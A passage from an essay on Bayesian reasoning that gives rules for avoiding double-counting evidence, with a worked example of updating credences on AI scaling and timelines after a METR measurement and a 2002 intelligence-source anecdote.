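2. **Trace opinions to their source.** When an expert's view changes, find out what changed it. If the cause is already in the log, the expert's opinion may help to interpret that entry, but it isn't another observation.
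3. **State the likelihoods before updating.** Write down how probable the observation is on each hypothesis, assuming everything already in the log. It is best to do this before the result is known.
4. **Update the shared cause first.** Then recalculate the beliefs that depend on it, instead of adjusting each one separately.

Suppose Helen, back at her original 40% for the claim that scaling works, hears that METR will soon publish the time horizon of a new model. She thinks it has a 60% chance of exceeding 24 hours if scaling works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. It does exceed 24 hours, and three commentators announce that the result has shortened their timelines. Helen makes one entry for the result, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and none for the announcements, because they are reactions to the same result. Her credence that scaling works rises to 57%. Using her old conditional probabilities,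 she then raises her credence in human-level AI by 2035 from 40% to 49%, and her credence that nobody solves alignment in time from 38% to 41%.

If METR later withdraws the measurement, Helen can find the entry, divide her odds on scaling by 2, and return all three credences to where they were. The Defense Intelligence Agency didn't do the equivalent in 2002. In May it issued a notice that one of its sources on the mobile laboratories was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and by July analysts were using it again.
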